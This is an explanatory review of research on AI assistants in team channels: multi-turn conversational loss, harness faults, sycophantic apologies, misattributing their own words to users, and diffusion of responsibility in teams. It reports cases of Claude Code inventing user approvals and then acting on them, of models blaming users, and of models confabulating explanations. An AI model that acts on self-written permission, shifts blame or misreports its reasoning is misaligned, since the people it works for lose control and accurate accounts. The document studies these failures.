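Laban and colleagues blame the model for answering too soon and then failing to recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that models answer early, but see this as a reasonable result of training them to be helpful, since people who ask for help seldom want a refusal or a string of questions. They think the main problem is a mismatch between what the user means and what the model assumes. For example, a user who replies to a wrong answer by adding another detail may be rejecting the answer, but the model may take the lack of an objection as approval.

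They divide the job into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

To answer correctly, a model must identify which of the user's possible intentions is the real one and then solve that problem. If it solves clearly stated problems 95% of the time but identifies the right problem only 60% of the time, it will be right in about 57% of conversations, leaving aside lucky answers to the wrong problem. Liu and colleagues argue that people leave out so much that several intentions fit the same words, so the model falls back on what a typical user would want. A bigger model predicts this more accurately, but that doesn't help a user who wants something else. They conclude that neither scale nor better training is enough on its own, and that the system needs evidence of how the individual user expresses things.

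This describes the middle of a conversation well, when the user has left things out, but it is less convincing for the end. By the last message in these experiments, the user has supplied everything. Models given the same pieces as a list did nearly as well as with the original instruction, even though they knew nothing about the user's habits.

The formula also assumes that once a model has the right intention, the rest of the conversation has no effect on its reply. Tack and colleagues came close to testing this by adding a correct statement of the current request to each message. In conversations with task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, but the model scored 80% with no conversation at all. On these figures, about two-thirds of the 15-point loss came from failing to work out the current request and one-third from something else, perhaps distraction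 by the old material. The split is rough because there were only 100 questions, but it suggests that Liu and colleagues have identified a large part of the problem, and that Laban and colleagues are right that old answers and requests still interfere when the current request is clear.

Some evidence supports the claim about scale. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5% on split instructions, below the much older and smaller GPT-4o-mini at 53.6%, although GPT-5.2 did better on complete ones. A reasoning model, DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking, lost more than a third of its score. Tack and colleagues likewise found that turning on GPT-5.1's reasoning mode made almost no difference.

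Liu and colleagues also cite the 2025 results as evidence that models of all sizes lose about the same share of their performance. They put this loss at about 60%, apparently by mistake, since the models kept roughly that share. More recent results vary too much to support a constant loss. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96% on complete programming tasks and 93% on split ones, and DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 98% to 95%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 dropped from 97% to 73% on a similar set. But Luna's score for tool calls fell from 87% to 41%.

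Chen and colleagues suggest that the recent emphasis on conversational coding may explain the progress in programming. If so, training can remove much of the loss in one kind of work without removing it in others. The loss also seems to be greater in the smallest models. Tack and colleagues found almost no difference between three sizes of GPT-5.4 on complete maths problems, but the smallest did clearly worse than the other two when the request changed.

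The amount of loss also varies between models of similar age. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) found that Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100 when questions came in pieces, while the higher-scoring GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4. The problem therefore persists in the newest models, but it is not an unavoidable effect of conversation. None of these studies covers the flagship models of late 2026.

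### What restating the conversation recovers

If models do better with a single complete message, an obvious remedy is to give them one. Laban and colleagues tried two simple versions. In a "recap", the user's last message repeats everything the user has said. In a "snowball", every user message repeats all the earlier ones. A recap works better but requires knowing which message will be the last, which is normally impossible in a real conversation.

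Tack and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the applicable conditions before answering. This helped GPT-5.5 somewhat, but less than giving it the correct list did. The correct list came from the experiment's answer key, so that result shows how much a perfect summary would help, not what a product can do today.

Liu and colleagues went further by putting a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant answers that request. Another model wrote the mediator's rules by comparing five failed conversations per task with the complete instructions that would have worked. One rule was to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, which would keep its early guesses out of the new request.

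The example rules that Liu and colleagues give would suit almost anyone, although they present the rules as a record of how a particular user communicates. The results are therefore better evidence for rewriting the conversation than for learning a user's habits. The benefit also depends on the mediator being right. If it writes 3 June in the new request by mistake, the assistant has no basis for correcting the date. In a channel, the mediator would also have to decide whose statements count.

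The table compares these remedies with two methods of retraining. The last column is the share of the loss that each remedy recovered, calculated from the average scores. In every row except the last, the "with" and "without" scores are for the same changing or split conversations. The last row averages four kinds of conversation.

| Remedy | Model | Without | With | Single message | Loss recovered |
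|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 18% |
| Snowball | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.8 | 31% |
| Recap | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 | 52% |
| Recap | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 | 44% |
| Correct request supplied | GPT-5.5 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 67% |
| Mediator | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| Mediator | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | 64 | 76 | 94 | 40% |
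| Learning from complete requests | Four smaller models | 40.3 | 51.1 | 84.7 | 24% |

The tests use different tasks and include different changes, so small differences between rows mean little. The fairest comparison is for GPT-4o-mini, which two studies tested on similar material. The mediator recovered more of the model's lost performance than a recap did, possibly because a recap leaves the assistant's old answers in the conversation.

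A lighter approach keeps the whole history and labels it. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) scores each of the user's earlier messages for relevance, based on how similar it is to the goal in meaning and wording and where it appears in the conversation. It labels messages with above-average scores "confirmed" and the rest "uncertain". This improved results for each of three older models on each of three tasks.

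The labels could be misleading in a launch thread because they measure a message's relevance, not whether anyone has confirmed it. Maya's two messages about the date are probably about equally relevant. In the paper's example, a maths problem about a dance class, the question itself is labelled "uncertain".

Laban and colleagues suggest a simpler version of the same idea, in which users ask the assistant to consolidate what they have told it and then take the result to a new conversation. A team could do this by starting a new thread with the current plan. Chen and colleagues found that even a clearly rejected suggestion can mislead a model, so it may help to leave out dates and ideas that no longer apply. But teammates who missed the discussion may want to see the old date so they know it has changed, so a team may need one version of the plan for people and a shorter one for the assistant.

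### What retraining recovers

Tack and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths conversations in which the request changes. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer was right. After fewer than 50 training steps, its score on changing conversations rose from 64% to 76%. Its score on single messages did not fall, going from 94% to 95%. The test used the same kind of maths problem as the training, so it is not yet known how far the skill carries over to other work.

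Chen and colleagues used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher reads a complete request that contains only what currently applies, so it leaves out any change the user has rejected. The student reads the full conversation and writes an answer. At each token of the answer, training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. After training, the student works from the conversation alone, and nobody has to write a summary.

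Across four models and four kinds of task, the teacher-and-student method raised average accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 7.1 for training the student to copy the teacher's finished answers. Tool calls improved most, by 21 points, while programming improved much less. Rejected suggestions remained difficult, with accuracy at about 39% under both methods. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems with a rejected change fell from 38% to 23% with the teacher-and-student method.

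These gains conflict with the claim that better training alone can't help, since neither method gave the model any information about an individual user. But the gains were partial, and the models were small. A team that buys an assistant can't retrain it, so most teams can address the problem only by changing the model's input.

### When the search goes wrong first

A team assistant often has to search old messages or documents before it can answer. If Luis asks "and what's still outstanding?" during a discussion of the launch, a search for those words alone may not find anything about the launch. Adding every earlier message to the search supplies the missing subject but also adds a lot of irrelevant text.

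Handa and Azad tested this with 750 questions that each require facts from several passages. They combined ten models with seven retrieval methods and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. When a question was split across several messages, the score fell by an average of 11.7% if the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% if it used only the latest. The true loss is probably larger, because they counted only the best answer in each conversation, and splitting the question gave the model more chances to answer.

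Part of the loss came from the wording of the search. BM25, a traditional method that matches words, found 46% of the needed passages from the original question but only 19% when the same information was given as conversational clues, even with all the clues in one message. Rewording caused a much smaller drop for three other methods, which first have a language model pick out the names or keywords in the question.

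Better searching did not solve the whole problem. Over a whole conversation, searches based on the latest message found more of the needed passages than a single search with the full question, yet the answers were worse. When Handa and Azad compared only cases in which both approaches had found all the needed passages, answers in the split conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, because the models had not put together the evidence they received.

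Restating the earlier clues can help with both the search and the answer. It could fully restore single-message performance for the three methods that pick out names or keywords, but it recovered only part of the loss for the others. If an assistant searches a channel, it therefore makes sense to consolidate the request before the search, not just before the reply, and to check how the search tool handles conversational language.

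### When the history does not reach the model

All these tests depend on the harness working correctly. When it doesn't, a good model can appear to have a poor memory. In early 2026, users complained for about two months that Claude Code had got worse. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the harness, not to the models.

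One of the faults involved Claude's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before a reply. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the harness to clear old thinking from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. The harness should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it clear old thinking at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic said this "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive". Claude could still work, but without its earlier reasoning it could lose track of why it had done something and do it again.

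Willison, a software developer, had 11 such idle sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Team threads go quiet overnight and at weekends, so a similar fault in a team assistant would affect a large share of threads. The fault would also be hard to spot, because the people in the thread would still see every message.

Harnesses also shorten histories on purpose, and a summary might leave out the new launch date or include both dates without indicating which came later. Liu and colleagues tested a plain summary of the conversation with GPT-4o-mini, and the average score rose only from 53.6% to 54.7%. Tool calls improved by 9 points, but database queries got worse by almost 8. A memory system called Mem0 reached 56.5%, still far below the mediator's 73.9%. These conversations were short enough for the model to read in full, so the results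 show the risks of a poor summary but don't measure the effect of cutting a thread that has run for months.

Model failures and harness failures need different repairs. A developer who has kept the exact input to the model can check it for Maya's message about 10 June. If the message is there, the model overlooked it, and a clearer restatement or a better model might help. If it is missing, changing the model won't help, and the developer has to fix how the harness selects or shortens the history.

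Luis can't see the input, but he can ask the assistant to quote the latest message about the launch date, then check the quotation against the thread himself. If the assistant correctly quotes the message about 10 June, it can reach that message, though perhaps only because the new question prompted a search. If it quotes the message about 3 June, the cause is still uncertain, but Luis at least knows which message to post again.

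## Why does an assistant deny its mistakes or attribute them to the user?

When Aisha objected to the launch date, the assistant apologised but wrongly named her as its source. It could also have erred by denying the mistake and insisting on 3 June, or by apologising and then repeating 3 June. Another error is to accept blame for a correct answer. Suppose the assistant had told Luis 10 June, and Luis, who remembered only Maya's first message, had said that this was wrong. If the assistant had apologised, anyone reading the channel might have concluded that the launch was back on 3 June.

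An assistant that accepts blame for a mistake it didn't make has a similar fault to one that deflects blame, because it responds to the pressure of the objection instead of following the record. The thread shows whether the date was wrong and who proposed it, however annoyed Aisha or Luis sounds. Researchers also need to challenge both right and wrong answers, since a model that gave in to every objection would get a perfect score if they challenged only wrong ones.

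### What models do when a user objects

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies to objections from 14 models. "Epistemic authority" here means a claim to know something or to have the right to advise on it. Each model first answered 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. The researchers then sent it six kinds of stock objection, each in mild, medium and strong wording.

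| What the objection attacks | Example | Questions it followed |
|---|---|---|
| The truth of the answer | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| The grounds for it | "That's baseless." | All |
| The model's competence | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All |
| Its fit with accepted knowledge | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations and advice |
| The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
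| The harm it could do | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

Another language model labelled four aspects of each reply: what happened to the original claim, whether authority stayed with the model or passed to an expert or the user, how accommodating the tone was, and what support the reply offered. It also recorded explicit apologies. Earlier tests mostly measured only whether a model changed its answer, so they didn't distinguish between a model that stood by its answer and one that apologised for it while repeating it.

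The tone of the replies was only loosely related to their content. Models accommodated the user in 85% of replies, by apologising, praising or agreeing, but kept their original claim in 65%. They apologised explicitly in 33%, and nearly 59% of those apologies came with an unchanged claim, so in about one reply in five the model apologised without changing its claim. When a user objected to its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, one model agreed that the user was right, apologised for the error and repeated 1989.

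Models apologized more often after stronger objections, at rates of 22.5% for mild objections, 33.1% for medium ones and 42.4% for strong ones. Alnasser and colleagues report no matching rise in revised claims, though they do not give the revision rate for each strength. They conclude that an apology mainly smooths over the disagreement. An apology is poor evidence of a correction, since models kept their claim in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of those without.

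The date of 1989 was right, and so were about 96% of the factual answers before the objection, so the factual questions mostly tested how models defend correct answers. They show little about what models do when they have made a mistake, and none of the labels records whether a reply blames the user. The finer labels, for whether a model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, are also rough, since two people who labelled the same replies agreed only 69% of the time.

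The models differed widely, even among the more capable ones. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies. An older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so in 40%, but Qwen2.5-7B, about the same size, did so in only 1.8%. When Grok 4.1 apologised, it still kept its claim more than 85% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often conceded when it apologised.

The same model could also hold firm against one objection and yield to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 percentage points more often than usual when the user called a fact false. GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 points less often than usual when the user warned that its advice could do harm. Caution may be reasonable after such a warning. In 49% of replies about legal advice, models deferred to someone else, often by recommending a lawyer. If Luis doubts the legal sign-off and the assistant tells him to ask the lawyers,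 it has referred him to the people who know whether they gave it.

### Why an objection can change a correct answer

Training probably explains part of this, because it teaches models to produce the agreeable replies that human raters prefer. Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after the user just asked whether they were sure. They also cite evidence that models are overconfident in their first answer and then overreact when contradicted. This could explain why the same model can deny an error in one conversation and abandon a correct answer in the next.

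Chatbots can also give in when a user repeats a false claim. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit in which researchers asked five chatbots about well-known films and novels, sometimes mentioning scenes that did not exist. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time, while Claude was the most resistant. When the researchers repeated a false claim about a Hitler reference, agreement rose by 28%. Munmun De Choudhury, who worked on the audit, said that models can recognise a claim as false and still affirm it if a user keeps pushing. Upgrading to a newer model may not help, because the latest version of a chatbot was not always the most resistant.

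Kelley's *Study* reports on longer conversations with seven models, the newest from about the start of 2025. Some of them swung between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so two colleagues asking in a channel at different moments could get opposite answers. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics. A team's launch date is a very obscure fact, so the assistant can only check a confident colleague's claim against the thread. Four of the models always corrected their errors when given a second chance, so they can accept corrections, but it is difficult to tell a correction from mere pressure.

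### Apologies without a correction

In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis in linguistics, Erdal (2025) used conversation analysis to examine how users held GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accountable for errors in logged conversations. This method goes through an exchange message by message to see how each responds to the one before. The thesis groups users' responses into four practices. Users contradicted the chatbot, tested it with questions they could already answer, suggested a cause for the error and asked it to confirm this, or complained to it directly.

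In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot for a paragraph on a Canadian court case about Nancy B., a patient who had asked doctors to switch off her respirator. The chatbot got the case wrong. After a correction, it apologised and wrote that her husband and parents had disagreed about treating her while she was in a vegetative state. The user replied that she had made the choice herself. The chatbot thanked the user and agreed, but in the same message it described her as being in a coma and unable to make decisions.

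The user then pasted in a long passage of correct information, and the chatbot repeated it accurately. But when asked for a paragraph on the ethics of the case, it brought back the disagreement with her parents. This time the user just asked for a version that left out the family, and the chatbot supplied one without apologizing. Erdal concludes that chatbots respond to how the user treats the error, apologizing or making excuses when accused and writing a new draft when given a plain instruction. For someone who only wants the right date in the channel, a plain instruction may work better.

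This collection can't show how common empty apologies are. Erdal found 19 of its 24 conversations by searching for two apologies in a row and analysed only six of the 24 in detail. Both models are also long out of date. The Nancy B. exchange still clearly shows why a team should check the content of a correction and not just its opening words.

### Which words were the model's own?

An assistant can also blame a user because it has lost track of who wrote what. The model tells speakers apart by the labels in its input, and it can overlook a label. It may then attribute its own guess to the user.

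Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one imagined from what one perceived. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In half the trials, the model saw two words and copied the second. In the other half, it saw one word and made up a second to go with it. The model wrote the second word in both kinds of trial, and it then had to say whether that word had originally come from outside or from itself.

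When asked immediately, all six models identified every word they had made up, but the prompt made this easier by showing whether they had received one word or two. In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the words they had received but only 38% of the words they had invented. They attributed the other 62% of their own words to the outside source.

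Most of the models could hardly tell their own words from external ones and tended to answer "external". The scores of 76% and 38% average 57%, while pure guessing would score 50%. One version of Gemma labeled nearly all its own words "external". Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did much better.

Telling the models whether they were right did not raise the overall average, but it evened out the two scores at about 57% each. The effect varied by model. One small Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers, while Llama 3.3 became more accurate in the shorter test but tended to be more confident when it was wrong. If an assistant confidently insists that Aisha supplied the date, its confidence may not indicate whether she did.

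Lists of word pairs are very different from a launch thread, and the models were small or old. Ranjan and colleagues also left the limit on input length at the software's default. If this cut off the start of the longer conversations, some of the apparent forgetting came from the test software rather than the models.

### A mark inside the model

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal basis of this ability in 25 open models. They inserted the same short text into a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's and as a system message. Only the label and its formatting differed, so the models could not use style or content to tell who had written the text.

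In 13 models, internal activity clearly distinguished the model's own message from the other two versions. The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Only seven recognised their own, though the standard was not high. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for the others. All seven were among the 13, which would happen by chance about four times in a thousand if recognition were unrelated to the difference in internal activity.

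Li and colleagues edited the activity of six of the seven models to test whether the mark caused the recognition. When they replaced the mark on the model's own message with the corresponding activity from a user message, the models almost stopped claiming the text as their own. The reverse edit made models claim messages labeled as the user's, though the effect was small in some models. The edited models still answered unrelated questions correctly at least 93% of the time.

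The edits also affected what some models did. In a guessing game, a message stated that its writer had chosen the secret number. A model that thought it had written the message should wait for a guess, and one that thought the user had written it should make a guess. Editing the mark pushed the models towards the wrong role in several versions of the game, although nobody had asked them who wrote the message. A model that misidentifies the writer of a message can therefore take the wrong action as well as blame the user wrongly.

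Neither benchmark scores nor the number of active parameters predicted which models had the mark. A harness could damage speaker attribution with a formatting change that looks harmless. The usual format for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning section in each of the model's past messages. When the researchers left these sections out and the model answered without reasoning, the probability that it recognised its own message fell from 79% to 10%.

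These experiments only tested whether models could distinguish themselves from everyone else. In a channel, several people may share the "user" label, so a model might identify every one of its own messages and still attribute Maya's date to Aisha.

### Instructions that nobody gave

Some users of Claude Code have seen the model attribute its own words to them during real work. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking it for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed them, wrote that they were all intentional and that it should deploy, and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the errors, so the damage was minor. In a second case, Claude asked whether to continue a flight search and replied to itself in Dwyer's voice that this was enough.

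That was in January 2026. In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) described more cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote itself an instruction to shut down an H100, an expensive AI processor, and attributed it to the user. In another, it asked whether it should save its progress and treated its own next words as permission. Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, running on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, sometimes wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" while it monitored training runs alone, and then followed them.

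Dwyer first blamed the harness software for labelling Claude's internal reasoning as a message from the user, which would have misled Claude about who wrote it. Dwyer added doubts about this explanation to the April article after readers reported similar confusion in other products, including ChatGPT, often in conversations close to the limit of the context window. The wording of the messages also casts doubt on it. "Please deploy" sounds like a user's request rather than a model's reasoning about a task, so the model may have continued past the end of its own turn and written the user's next one.

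Both explanations can be true at once. A model might invent the message, and the harness might then store it under the wrong label or fail to stop it. The exact input to the model would help distinguish the two errors. If the invented message is labelled as the user's, the harness gave the model a false record. If it is labelled as the model's own, the record was correct and the model misread it.

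Anthropic does not appear to have answered these reports directly. In April, it explained that the bug that repeatedly cleared old reasoning had left Claude Code working "increasingly without memory of why" it was doing something. This bug could make such confusion worse, but it can't have caused Dwyer's first examples because Anthropic introduced it two months later, on 26 March.

In one case on Young's page, Claude proposed saving some changes and then approved its own proposal. When the user interrupted, Claude said that the approval message had looked like the user's but wasn't, and that it would disregard it. It did not say that it had written the message. In a team, the others might assume that a colleague had given the approval.

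### From "we" to "you"

An assistant can also shift blame to the user by changing a single pronoun. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a long session in which Bensen and a model wrote a document together. Bensen asked whether "we" were really sneaking another section into the methodology, and the model replied that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". According to Bensen, they shared the problem, but the model left out its own part just when the question of responsibility came up.

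This is one exchange from the author's own work, and the author alone interpreted it. There was no controlled test, because the relevant history was spread over too many messages to recreate easily. The case can't show how often such shifts happen, whether a long conversation causes them, or whether the mention of responsibility prompted this one. The model might have written "you" in reply to any question about the document.

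Bensen tested a second case on other models. A user had written that they would return to a software framework and unify it one day, but needed a way around it now. The model praised the decision and promised a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen reads this as turning a postponed commitment into a rejected one. None of the ten model families tested identified the reversal without help.

Bensen takes this as a sign that such distortions are very hard for models to detect. The models may instead have read the plan as being only about today's work, which it could have been. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because the study used only one judge and its prompts changed along the way. Either way, a team should not rely on a second model to detect that a summary has left out a postponed decision.

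### Can a model explain its own error?

If Aisha asks the assistant why it gave the wrong date, it will probably offer a reason, but Erdal's conversations show that such reasons can be unreliable. One user complained after receiving three broken links to a laptop maker's support page. The chatbot said the link might have changed since it last checked, but it had never checked any link. Another user asked why it had given the wrong number for an asteroid and whether it had hallucinated. The chatbot denied hallucinating and blamed an error in "the information provided". When the user asked where that information came from, it said there was no specific outside source.

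A leading question can also supply the answer. A third user asked the chatbot whether some broken links were fake websites it had made. The chatbot immediately said they were and apologised for misleading the user. The same user had earlier told it to make up answers when it didn't know them, which explains the links more simply than a plan to deceive does.

Erdal argues that a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier reply and so can't meaningfully explain it. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest a slightly weaker conclusion, because in some models the internal activity retains information about the source of an earlier message, and this information affects later answers. But in the same experiments, changing that activity made models claim to have written text labeled as the user's. A model's report about itself can therefore depend on its internal activity and still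 be false.

Often the model has also lost its earlier reasoning. Young quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that reasoning is discarded between turns, and Anthropic's, which says that Claude keeps it by default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards but did not in earlier versions. A harness can still remove it from these newer models. Without its earlier reasoning, a model must reconstruct its reasons from the visible conversation, much as an outside reader would.

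Asking the model whether it can see its old reasoning does not settle the question. When Young asked Opus 4.8, it first said it was uncertain and, after some pushing, said it could not, but Young notes that it may just have been agreeing. A commenter tried a better test on an Opus model, asking it to invent a story in its hidden reasoning and describe the story in the next turn. The description stayed similar when the commenter regenerated it alone, but changed when they regenerated the story too. This suggests that the model could still read the story, although the commenter ran only one informal trial.

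Such explanations can easily be mistaken for evidence. Bensen's paper supports its account of the second case partly with statements from several models that one phrase had drawn too much attention. But those models were explaining a reply from another model, and they could not observe that model's internal activity. Their agreement may show only that they had learned similar ways of talking about language models.

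A developer can test an assistant's explanation of an error by changing the supposed cause. If the assistant says it took 3 June from an old memory note, the developer can delete the note and ask Luis's question again several times. If the assistant still answers 3 June, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If the old date disappears, the note did contribute to the error, though the assistant may only have guessed that it had.

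## What happens in a team when the assistant is wrong?

Aisha caught the wrong launch date because she had agreed to the new one, but no one questioned the legal sign-off. A shared channel should be a good place to catch errors, since every answer has several readers. If four people check independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

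People may check less when they know that others are reading, but each person's chance of noticing the error would have to fall from 30% to about 8.5% before four readers did no better than one. A bigger problem is that people rarely check independently. If none of the four has spoken to the lawyers, they may all miss the invented sign-off because each assumes that one of the others arranged it. And noticing an error doesn't help Luis unless somebody tells him before he acts on it.

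### Do teams check less carefully?

In *The Impact of Generative AI Hallucination on Coding Performance*, Currim, Srinivasan and Tripathi (2025) ran an experiment with individual developers and teams. Hallucinated answers lowered performance, and hallucinated code did more harm in teams. Performance fell less among developers with more expertise.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The greater harm in teams could have several causes. Teammates might check each other's code less carefully, or build on a faulty function before anyone tests it. A team may also have more to lose because it would score higher without the bad advice. If bad advice lowers a team's score from 80 to 60 and an individual's from 60 to 50, the team loses more but still writes better code.

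*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 students through a university data analytics course with three individual assignments and three in fixed teams. After each assignment, the students reported whether they had used a language model and how they had checked its output. The table includes only the cases where a student used a model. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and leaves out the first team assignment, which was about planning and involved no coding.

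| | Alone | In teams | In teams, without the planning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 59.5% | 20.5% | about 22% |
| Did not check at all | 3.7% | 8.1% | about 5% |

Students were much less likely to run tests when they worked in teams, even when the assignment involved code. But most of the increase in students who checked nothing came from the planning task.

Nizamani and colleagues suggest that each student may have assumed that a teammate would catch any mistakes. The teams may instead have divided the work. If one member of each four-person team ran the tests, 25% of students would report running tests, which is close to what the survey found. Some teams may also have left the use of the language model to one member, since 18 of 95 students regularly used a model when working alone but not in teams, and only three did the opposite.

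The survey may exaggerate the fall in testing. Students could tick several ways of checking, and the published statistics imply that they ticked about 1.6 per assignment when working alone but about one in teams. They may have checked in fewer ways, or ticked only their main method on the team surveys. The study is evidence that individuals tested less in teams, but it did not measure how many errors got through, so it does not show whether teams missed more.

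Social loafing is when people put in less effort because they are in a group. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) looked for it in seven groups of four who worked with a chatbot on Discord (*Generative AI as a Teammate*). Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to develop their own ideas, and the researchers concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing.

That set-up resembles a team channel more closely than the students' course did, but seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The task was also to brainstorm and evaluate ideas, and people who contribute plenty of ideas may still not look up a date the chatbot gave them.

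### Who takes responsibility for the assistant's work?

The way a company describes its assistant may affect how carefully people check it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, reports a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. In the survey, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% worked for organisations that listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. The researchers followed the survey with an experiment.

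Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents had been drafted by an AI tool, others by ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and the rest by Alex, a human employee they supervised. The documents were the same in each case. Afterwards, the managers divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

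Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. The table shows the results for that group. Each "AI employee" figure is the "AI tool" average plus the estimated effect of the label.

| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
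| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The review score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. It fell by about 16%. Describing the author as a human employee did not produce a similar fall, so the managers were not simply treating ALEX-3 like any other subordinate.

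BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers in the study found 18% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee. It gives nearly the same shifts in responsibility as the table but doesn't mention that they come from a minority of the managers. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also leaves this out. A reader of either account could easily conclude that the label affects managers in general, which the experiment did not find.

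The result for the minority is also less certain than these summaries suggest. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the companies chose whether to put AI on their charts. Those that did tended to be larger and were more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern and found no evidence that they did.

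In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the effect with a spreadsheet. People normally blame themselves for mistakes in a spreadsheet, Wiles says, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". A team assistant with a name, a profile picture and a place in the channel could plausibly have the same effect, though the experiment tested people reviewing documents on their own.

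Matthew Kropp of BCG, who also worked on the study, told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review were "passing the buck". The study's payment rules support a kinder interpretation. The researchers paid managers for requesting another review if they had missed more than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most, so managers who had reviewed badly were right to ask for help. Whether a second review helps the organisation depends on the second reviewer, who may assume that the first one was careful.

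*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports similar worries about responsibility from interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. When the interviewees thought of a language model as a tool, they treated its errors as a limitation or misuse, and a person was clearly responsible for the result. When they thought of it as a teammate, they found it harder to say who was responsible. One researcher said that "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

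Some interviewees still liked having a model as a teammate for brainstorming if a person made the final decision. Others narrowed the model's task or added reviews until its role was clear, and some teams dropped a capable system because they couldn't agree on its role. These interviews are mostly about decisions on how to build and use a system. They show what practitioners expect to go wrong with responsibility, but not how often colleagues blame each other after an error.

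In a private chat, few parties can be blamed for an error. In *Should I Delegate?*, Wang, Grange and colleagues (2024) planned an experiment around blame falling on the user, the tool, or both. In a team channel, blame can also fall on the colleague who set up the assistant and everyone who read the answer without objecting. The assistant may also name the wrong person as responsible, as it did with Aisha.

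Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes. People in the launch channel would then know whom to ask, but this would not by itself make the assistant's answers more accurate. If Maya becomes the owner, she will need time to check what the assistant posts and authority to correct its notes or switch it off.

### What does checking cost?

Luis asked for the launch date to avoid reading the thread. To check the answer, he has to read at least part of it, which uses up some of the time he hoped to save. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, who studies automated decision support at Georgia Tech, calls this kind of work the "verification burden".

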